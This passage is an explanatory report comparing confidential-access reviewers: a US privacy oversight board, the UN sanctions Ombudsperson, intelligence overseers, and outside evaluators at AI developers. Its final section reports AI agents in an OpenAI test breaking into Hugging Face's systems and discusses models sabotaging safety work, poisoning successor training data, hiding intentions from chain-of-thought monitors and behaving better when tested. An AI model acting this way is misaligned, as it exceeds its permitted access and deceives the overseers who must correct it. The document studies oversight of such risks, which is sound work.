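The Volokh Conspiracy's post openly favours renewing the power, and the figures support its case. Only someone with clearance could have collected such figures. But staff cannot replace the members' votes. In 2014, readers could see that three members thought a programme illegal and two did not. The 2026 report could not include the views of the three members Trump had dismissed, who might have interpreted the same figures differently. Staff lack even the uncertain protection that members claim, so they may be more careful about criticising the government.

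### Why Europe noticed

European companies send large amounts of personal data to the United States. EU law makes this much easier when the European Commission has decided that the receiving country protects the data adequately. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, largely because of American surveillance. When the Commission approved a third, the Data Privacy Framework, in 2023, it cited the Board as one of the bodies that oversee the intelligence agencies. The Board was also meant to check how the agencies handled complaints from Europeans.

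In a letter to Congress that the Brennan Center (2025) published about a week after the dismissals, a coalition of campaign groups argued that a weakened Board increased the risk that the framework would fail in European courts. The groups wanted Congress to act, so they had reason to stress the danger. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, but it judged the Commission's decision on the facts of 2023, before Trump removed the members.

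A foreign government that relies on a cleared reviewer cannot read the secret files itself and usually has no say over whether the reviewer keeps the job. The Commission had accepted a safeguard that the President could disable within a week.

### Security of tenure

A redaction usually leaves a trace, and the reviewer, who knows what the passage contained, can complain to Parliament or Congress. But a government can also silence reviewers by dismissing them before they finish a report. The report may then never exist, and nobody can point to what it would have contained. A reviewer who knows that dismissal is possible may also soften the next report, even if the government has not objected to a particular one.

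Independence therefore requires written grounds for dismissal, and preferably a decision by someone other than the official under review. The Australian Act meets the first condition. The appeal judges found that the American statute met neither clearly enough. Clearer wording might not have protected the Board's members either, because the Supreme Court struck down the grounds for dismissal listed in the trade commission's statute. Anyone who designs such an office has to check whether the country's constitution allows these protections against dismissal.

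The Board's quorum rule made it more vulnerable, because the President could silence it by removing just enough of its five members to leave fewer than three. Without that rule, five members should be harder to silence than one. A rule that allowed any remaining member to publish a report would have made the dismissals less effective.

Long terms do not solve this problem if the government can end them early. LeBlanc had a six-year term, twice as long as the 2010 Act allowed an Australian Monitor, but Trump dismissed him halfway through it.

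## The UN Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida sanctions list

The British, Australian and American reviewers each examine one state's secrets. The closest equivalent in an international body is the Ombudsperson, who handles requests from people on the United Nations' list of supporters of Al-Qaida and Islamic State. The Ombudsperson reads material that many governments supply voluntarily and recommends whether a name should stay on the list. The role covers individual cases, not the merits of the sanctions as a whole.

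### Listing and the Kadi judgments

A committee of all 15 UN Security Council members keeps the list. A government proposes a name, and the committee adds it if no member objects. States must then freeze the person's assets, stop them travelling and prevent anyone from supplying them with arms (Security Council Report (2024), *Counter-Terrorism*). The person has no chance to reply before being listed. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who became Ombudsperson in 2022, wrote that a petitioner "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing" (Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*).

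In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The European Union copied the UN list into its own law and froze his assets in Europe. Kadi denied supporting terrorism, but nobody showed him the evidence against him. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could review a freeze required by the Security Council. The court held that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property, and gave the EU three months to fix the violations.

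After the judgment, European governments might have to break either EU law or a binding decision of the Security Council. The UN's existing remedy was weak, because the "focal point" in the UN secretariat had received requests for removal since 2006 but did not judge them (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026). In December 2009 the Council created the Ombudsperson in resolution 1904. An international court with power over the list was apparently never a realistic option. Lang (2021) titled a section on the negotiations "Why a court was never in the cards" in *Non-Judicial Adjudication in International Law*.

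At first the Ombudsperson could gather information and set out the arguments but could not recommend whether to remove a name from the list. Any committee member could also block a removal by objecting. Resolution 1989 changed both rules in June 2011. Kadi used the new procedure, and the committee removed him from the list in October 2012.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in Kadi's favour again in July 2013. It said judges must check that at least one of the reasons for a listing has a solid factual basis. If the authorities will not show the court their evidence, the judges must decide on what they have. No EU body had produced evidence to support the allegations against Kadi. The Court also said that the UN procedure, even after its improvements, did not provide effective judicial protection. That is hard to dispute, because the Ombudsperson is not a court and cannot order anyone to produce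 a document.

### A request for removal, step by step

The petitioner writes to the Ombudsperson, who forwards the request to the committee and asks the relevant governments for information. These include each state that proposed the listing (a "designating state") and the petitioner's states of residence and nationality. They normally have four months to reply, and the Ombudsperson can allow two more. If no designating state opposes removal, the Ombudsperson can shorten this stage.

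The next stage, called the dialogue, lasts two months and can run for two more. The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner, usually in person, and often meets officials on the same trip. Malanjum considered such interviews critical for judging whether a petitioner was credible. Malanjum (2025) reported in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* that in one recent case he could not contact the petitioner directly for security reasons, so he spoke to a relative and a lawyer instead.

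The Ombudsperson then writes a confidential report recommending whether to keep the person on the list. The recommendation depends on whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, regardless of whether the committee was right to list the person originally. A conviction in a national court is not decisive, because the court may have been answering a different question. The Ombudsperson compares the information behind the judgment with all the other information, including what the petitioner says.

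The Ombudsperson presents the report to the committee. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them or one member asks for the matter to go to the Security Council. Lawyers often call this "reverse consensus". Previously, a single member's objection was enough to keep someone on the list.

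The option of going to the Council weakens this protection. The sanctions stay in force until the Council decides, and any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a decision. A permanent member might therefore be able to keep a name on the list, but it would have to take the dispute to the full Council.

Malanjum's two reports give the dates of five recent cases:

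| Case | Request sent to committee | Report submitted | Report presented | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 26 May 2023 | 26 March 2024 | 5 July 2024 | Kept, 5 July 2024 |
| 107, Yassine Chekkouri | 23 June 2023 | 23 April 2024 | 21 June 2024 | Removed, 23 August 2024 |
| 108 | 21 September 2023 | 20 July 2024 | 7 October 2024 | Kept, 7 October 2024 |
| 109, Lionel Dumont | 28 December 2023 | 28 October 2024 | 23 December 2024 | Removed, 21 February 2025 |
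| 111 | 12 February 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 7 March 2025 | Kept, 7 March 2025 |

Each case took between 12 and 14 months. The committee decided to keep three names on the list the same day it heard the report, but the two removals came 60 and 63 days later. This suggests that members let the time limit run out, so they did not have to vote for removal. A government can therefore accept a removal without publicly supporting someone it once helped label a terrorist.

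By 28 March 2025 the Office had accepted 112 requests and completed 105 of them, of which 72 succeeded and 33 failed. As a result, 67 people and 28 organisations came off the list. The Office stated in 2024 that the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

That is a remarkable record for an adviser with no power to decide. The recommendations may have been well reasoned, or successive Ombudspersons may have avoided making ones that a powerful state would fight. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the reports are confidential.

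Few people now apply. The Office had accepted 99 requests by December 2021, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021), and accepted only 13 more over the next three years and three months. Malanjum thought that many listed people, particularly in South-East Asia, did not know they could apply. The people with the strongest cases may also have applied already.

### Access depends on each state's consent

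No government has a legal duty to show the Ombudsperson its secret files, so the Office has asked governments one at a time to agree on terms for sharing classified information. The Office lists 21 states with an agreement or arrangement, beginning with Switzerland in February 2011, plus Syria, which agreed to share information case by case. Malanjum's reports give a total of 22, plus one ad hoc arrangement.

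Britain and France signed early, and the United States joined in November 2015. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan and Indonesia are not on the published list. Chile, Norway and Sweden are also missing, although they belong to a group of 13 states that presses for fairer UN sanctions procedures. The Office had 19 agreements or arrangements in 2017, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2017), and only Italy and Iraq have joined the list since.

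A signed arrangement with a state settles beforehand which of its secrets the Ombudsperson may see and how much of that information can go into the report. States can share secrets without one, and some have, but officials then have to negotiate these terms during a case, when the deadlines leave them little time.

Signing also does not oblige a state to answer. In the six months to September 2024, Malanjum received 17 submissions containing information. Four states told him they had nothing to share, and in the two cases that ended in that period, seven states did not reply. Some designating states sent detailed material, but at least one gave only its position on whether the name should stay on the list.

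Originator control limits what the Ombudsperson can read and disclose. The state that holds a document decides whether the Ombudsperson may read it, and if an ally supplied the document, the ally must consent first. The Security Council's 2024 resolution renewing the Office's mandate confirms that the Ombudsperson must respect any confidentiality limits set by the state where the information originated. The Ombudsperson may therefore read material that the committee and the petitioner are not allowed to see, and must then write a report that persuades the committee without revealing it.

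Suppose state A has listed the treasurer of a charity because of a phone call that its ally, state B, intercepted. The treasurer asks for removal and produces bank records that account for every payment. State B does not let state A share the recording, so state A can tell the Ombudsperson only that it still considers him dangerous. The Ombudsperson has the treasurer's records and an unsupported assertion from state A, and will probably recommend removal. State A must then either persuade all the other committee members to keep him on the list, take the matter to the Security Council, or accept his removal.

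Malanjum's approach supports this outcome. He wrote that he based his analysis only on information gathered during the request and made no assumptions about what the committee might have seen when it listed the person. Once a petitioner gave reasons for removal, he expected the designating state to answer them or at least explain why the original reasons were still valid.

A government that withholds its best evidence therefore risks losing the listing. The EU's Court of Justice applied much the same principle in Kadi's case in 2013. The risk of losing a listing gives states a stronger reason to cooperate with the Ombudsperson than officials have to cooperate with the British Independent Reviewer, who can only complain if they refuse him something. The drawback is that a dangerous person may come off the list because a state would rather protect its source than keep the sanction.

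The principle works because the Ombudsperson answers a narrow question about one person, and the answer favours the petitioner if the evidence is insufficient. A reviewer who examines whether an agency is behaving properly has no such default. The principle also gives a state no reason to reveal evidence that helps the petitioner. An intelligence service that knows its informant has withdrawn an accusation can hand over the accusation without disclosing the withdrawal. The Ombudsperson can look for contradictions in other states' replies, public sources and the interview, but cannot search the service's files.

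### Who may read the report

For years petitioners received only a summary of the Ombudsperson's reasons. The 2024 resolution entitles them to a redacted copy of the report itself, whether or not their petitions succeed. Malanjum thought this gave them a "nearly complete overview" of the information, because the redactions would cover only security concerns.

However, the copy arrives after the decision. Dumont received his 26 days after the committee removed him from the list. A copy that arrives then can help someone prepare a second request, but it comes too late to correct a mistake in the first. During the dialogue, petitioners learn only what the states allow the Ombudsperson to tell them. The UN procedure does not guarantee them the core of the allegations, which an excluded person in some British cases has a right to know even if disclosure would harm security.

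Governments outside the committee have gained more access than petitioners have. In 2017, an interested state had to ask the Ombudsperson for a copy of the report, and the committee had to approve the request. A state now receives one automatically if it supplied substantive information, proposed the listing, or is the petitioner's state of nationality or residence. Representatives of states that took part can also attend the Ombudsperson's presentation and comment on the case. Malanjum thought this openness helped maintain these states' trust. Within the committee, however, only the permanent members always have access to reports on a person's earlier requests, which leaves newer members at a disadvantage when that person applies again.

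The public sees none of these reports. The committee announces the names of people it removes, but keeps the names of unsuccessful petitioners confidential. In September 2024 one government suggested publishing reports on successful cases. Malanjum liked the idea, provided the reports were redacted, because states might share less information if they expected publication. He raised it with the committee's chair that October, and in March 2025 he was waiting for a new chair to continue the discussion with.

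The Ombudsperson is in a similar position to Anderson, whose unpublished review of September 2014 made him in effect a confidential adviser. But Anderson had to rely on ministers to adopt his advice, while the Ombudsperson's recommendation for removal takes effect unless others act to stop it. This reverse-consensus rule gives the Ombudsperson influence that a British reviewer has to get from publicity. Unlike publicity, though, the rule does not let outsiders check the quality of the Ombudsperson's reasoning.

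The Ombudsperson reports publicly to the Security Council twice a year on how the Office works. These reports have revealed governments' failures to reply and the Office's problems with money and independence.

### A consultant's contract

Successive Ombudspersons have complained that the UN did not give them a properly independent office. In 2014 and 2015 Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, reported that the arrangements for budget and staff "lack the critical features of autonomy" (reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal). The UN secretariat hires the Ombudsperson as a consultant and manages the office's money and administration. The secretariat also serves the Security Council, whose sanctions committee the Ombudsperson must be willing to contradict.

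Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, the third Ombudsperson, took over in 2018 and resigned in 2021. His successor, Malanjum, told the committee in November 2023 that he shared his predecessors' view that the contract and structure did not fully guarantee independence (UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023)). He added that nobody had ever approached him about how to decide a case. Ten months later he wrote that states should not "attempt to influence or coax" the Ombudsperson towards an outcome, though he did not accuse any state of having tried.

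The Council responded in 2024 by asking the secretariat to "further" strengthen the Office. Malanjum acknowledged that officials increasingly let him manage his own staff, but said their measures did not resolve the structural problems. He also worried about who would protect the staff's independence when the Ombudsperson's post was empty, since the Office has no deputy.

Then the UN ran short of cash. In one case the secretariat had no money for Malanjum's trip, so he cancelled interviews with a petitioner and a character witness, and meetings with officials in the country's capital. The committee extended the deadline by two months, and he travelled once funds were available. Travel money also affects access to secrets, because some governments will discuss sensitive security information only in person. Translation took longer, which delayed the acceptance of new requests and the committee's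 discussion of finished reports. Malanjum's contract became less secure because it depended on budget approval and the UN could not guarantee the funding for long periods.

On 4 March 2025 Malanjum submitted his resignation, effective from 1 October. The UN Secretary-General had reappointed him the previous June until February 2027, the maximum the UN's rules allowed according to the *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024). Malanjum's report to the Council gave no reason for his resignation, but said he had given early notice so that the UN could find a successor in time. He also warned the person who had made the newest request that his departure would affect the case.

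His caution was justified. When Prost was about to leave in 2015, the UN had neither named a successor nor made a plan for her open cases, and Opinio Juris' *UN Ombudsperson Kimberly Prost to Leave Post in July* (2015) took this as a sign that some states did not want the Office to work well. Her successor, Catherine Marchi-Uhel, left on 7 August 2017, and the Secretary-General did not appoint Kipfer Fasciati until 24 May 2018 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018). President Trump stopped the American Board from making decisions by dismissing its members, but an international office with one decision-maker can stop working just because governments and officials are slow.

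The Office is temporary. Its mandate ends on 17 June 2027 unless the Security Council renews it, and any permanent member could veto the renewal. Disputes among Council members can also affect its work. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that in 2025 the members could not agree in time on who would chair their sanctions committees, so the Council's president, a post that rotates every month, took over the chairs' duties. It is harder for a reviewer to get a committee to change its procedures when the person chairing it changes every month. The members failed to agree again in 2026, and The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reported that August that the disagreement was still going on.

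### The other sanctions lists

The Ombudsperson serves only the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list. Most people on the Security Council's sanctions lists are now there for reasons other than terrorism, as Biersteker and van den Herik point out in *Enhancing the legitimacy of UN Security Council sanctions* (2026). They have to use the focal point for delisting instead. In July 2024 the Council strengthened the focal point in resolution 2744 but did not extend the Ombudsperson's mandate to other lists.

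The Kadi litigation probably explains part of this difference. European courts threatened to stop EU governments from carrying out the Al-Qaida sanctions, and the Security Council improved the procedure for that list. Council members who dislike independent review can resist it for lists where they face less pressure.

### National overseers and shared intelligence

National overseers have also tried to follow secrets across borders by working with each other. The "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) agree to exchange by default all the signals intelligence they gather, according to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). Their overseers, however, have no matching right to see one another's files.

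Suppose a Belgian intelligence service tells a Dutch one that a man may have fought in Syria, but that this is unconfirmed. The Dutch service passes on his name without the warning, and Danish officers arrest him at an airport. The Belgian overseer can see that the original message was careful. The Dutch overseer can find out that the warning was dropped, but not what happened to the man. The Danish overseer sees an arrest based on information that seemed reliable. Each overseer might reasonably clear its own service unless it learns what the others know.

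Overseers from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland addressed this problem in a joint statement in November 2018. Each had examined how its own country's services exchanged information about suspected foreign fighters. They compared their methods and general conclusions, but secrecy laws prevented them from discussing classified details, even those their services had already shared with each other. They warned of a gap in oversight and asked for permission to share more with each other.

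Several legal limits keep such overseers within their own borders. National law gives each one power only over its own country's agencies, so it cannot question foreign officials or demand foreign files. It may commit a crime if it shows secret papers to a foreign colleague. Originator control may stop it from passing on intelligence that its own agencies received from abroad. Sometimes an overseer's formal powers do not cover the foreign material its own agencies hold. GCHQ, for example, refers confidential material from partners to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner only voluntarily.

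The Ombudsperson can compare several countries' evidence about one person, which the five overseers could not do, but only if each country agrees to supply it. The Five Eyes overseers have had their own council since 2016 and use it mainly to compare methods and discuss common problems.

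## Outside reviewers with confidential access at AI developers

Some AI developers have begun to let outsiders read confidential material about their models and publish a verdict on it. The outsider signs a nondisclosure agreement, which takes the place of a security clearance, and the company decides how much to show. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed confidential material at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

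### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might commit sabotage. It defined sabotage as actions a model takes by itself, against its developers' intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the data used to train its successors. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The report described the exercise as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose.

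METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on the same day. METR had started its official review on 20 August. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

METR also listed the assumptions it needed to make and asked Anthropic to confirm or correct each one. Some concerned the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to look for bad intentions, so training that penalises suspicious thoughts could teach a model to hide them. Anthropic first said it had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible,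 and revised parts of its report.

In the Agent X case, IPCO also questioned an assurance, but MI5 repeated it and IPCO gave way. METR got a better result because it asked for the evidence behind the answer and Anthropic was willing to look for it. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer, and METR had few ways to catch this. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic let METR interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but METR managed to interview only one before publishing. That person's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

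Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details such as how the company filters training data and how its models differ from one another. METR agreed that these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and it thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance. It also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction. Only one group of redactions affected METR's assessment, and Anthropic added a summary of that group at METR's suggestion. Readers therefore had METR's judgment of whether the missing passages mattered, while readers of a British report have to trust the author and the government about them.

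METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but partly for different reasons. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its intentions during complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on bad aims almost by instinct, without writing them down, and might learn to recognise tests and behave better in them. It considered this unlikely in Opus 4, mainly because the model's abilities were limited. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research.

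An earlier draft of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. The corrections improved the report but also hid from readers how much METR had originally found wrong with it.

The nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that the check was only for leaks, not for its conclusions, but that would be weak protection if a company disliked a conclusion. The review does not mention payment. METR has since said its standard policy is to take no money from a developer for an independent assessment but to accept free use of the developer's models.

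### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law, to protect privacy or trade secrets, or to keep dangerous information from people who could exploit it. It must disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason.

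The policy obliges Anthropic to obtain a full external review only when two conditions are met:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically accelerating progress in AI.
- The redactions are so important that someone reading only the public version could not judge whether the conclusions are right.

The company decides whether the first condition applies. The second applies if the chief executive, the board, the official in charge of the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks the redactions are that serious. Since April 2026 the Trust, a governance body separate from the board, has also been able to request a review at any time, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. Management therefore doesn't choose the reviewer alone, whereas the British Home Secretary needs no such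 approval to choose the Independent Reviewer.

Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. Their income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They receive the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. They must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

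On paper, these publication rights are much stronger than the informal understanding of 2025. But the reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, when the chief executive has already approved it, so their criticism can come too late to affect the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it may require the review to come first in future. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research group GovAI, welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

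The policy is also voluntary. Anthropic's board can change it after consulting the Trust, and the company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened external review, but the July version weakened an internal check. Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises to show it to at least 200 employees. It argued that a growing company needed to restrict its most sensitive information.

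METR has reviewed one section of the first Risk Report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low. METR (2026) published two versions of its review on 8 May, one on the text it originally received and one on the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and advised people to read the original. Publishing both solves the problem with the 2025 review, because readers can see what METR criticised before Anthropic improved its report. Anthropic had found in February that Opus 4.6 did not cross its previous threshold for AI research, so the policy apparently did not require this review.

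METR used the same method in March for a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions (METR 2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' records. Two were from METR, and the third was from Redwood Research and worked under contract to METR. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August.

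METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions on 29 July. These included which models had taken part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded several other subjects:

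- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced this behaviour;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were adequate.

OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered. In November, California sued OpenAI and alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may be able to answer that allegation, but not with METR's report, because METR had agreed not to investigate the wider pattern.

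METR originally had two days on OpenAI's premises. After METR raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. At first the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On the last visit it received a broader set of 1,196, which OpenAI had found with a simple search, and METR concluded that it now had the vast majority of the relevant activity. If the team had left after two days, its findings would have depended on OpenAI's selection.

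METR acknowledged other limits. The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team used AI agents to analyse them, and the agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, so their analysis may not have been impartial.

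OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The two sides negotiated how to describe the redactions. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where the text said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

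METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, it admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. Few reviewers admit to this kind of pressure. METR knew that its next investigation would also depend on an invitation, so it could feel this pressure without any threat from OpenAI.

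### The pledges of September 2026

The incident increased demands for closer outside scrutiny. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wanted evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo stood to gain from this arrangement, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

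That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise on 12 September. At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who would fund these evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

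In the negotiations with evaluators that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR publicly proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions and limits on access. Anthropic became more flexible and announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's.

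Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These concerns are real, and METR accepted similar ones in 2025. But the facts a company most wants to hide from competitors may also be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks, as a person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters.

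OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
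| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Company's power over the text | Redactions in narrow categories, no veto | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
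| Evaluator's right of reply | Can publicly challenge redactions | Can explain how redactions and limits affect its conclusions |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to a British reviewer's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison overstates the reviewers' independence, because a bank inspector works for the regulator and the bank cannot remove the inspector.

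Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in this tier. It published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge.

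### What Apollo's staff may hear and repeat

Apollo's terms are most restrictive about conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

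OpenAI has some reason to want this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But the rule lets the company's official account override what individual employees say. In the Agent X case, MI5's official account was false, and some of its staff knew the truth. An evaluator reviewing MI5 under the same rule could have reported only that the agency had declined to confirm something, and readers would have had to guess what.

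Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show what doubts staff had raised before the company settled on its official position. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

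Another dispute may have made employees more cautious. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the case has a reason to avoid evaluators, regardless of the terms of Apollo's contract.

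Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the programme did not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-like access. This criticism seems right for Apollo, whose access is limited to agreed claims and periods. METR has more freedom. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

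None of these embedded projects seems to have produced a full public report by the end of November 2026. Apollo has promised two, but its four-month project would run until March 2027 even if it had started immediately. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential. Those explanations will be the first test of the terms, because they should show what OpenAI withheld in practice.

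### Selection, money and the next invitation

The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than METR does.

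There is a similar doubt about Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four partners. It studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

Nonprofits avoid some of these conflicts by raising their own money, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with several on that basis. But they have far less money and far fewer staff than the companies they examine. METR placed six people at Anthropic around the time it was preparing two assessments at OpenAI. An evaluator that funds itself may still need the company's computers and models, as METR did in August.

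Including several companies in a review can dilute the influence of any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on confidential information from more than one developer, and none had the right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. It also warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

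Of the three ingredients of independent review, access has improved most. In 2025 METR received selected documents and answers, and a year later six of its staff had offices and laptops inside Anthropic. Publication rights have also improved, though unevenly. Independence remains the weakest, because evaluators have no protection comparable to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's protection against dismissal. A developer can decline to renew a contract, narrow the next one or choose a milder evaluator without explaining why. Other companies and the public could still notice that an evaluator had lost its access after a critical report, but the evaluator could no longer say what was happening inside the developer.

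### A legal duty to have an audit

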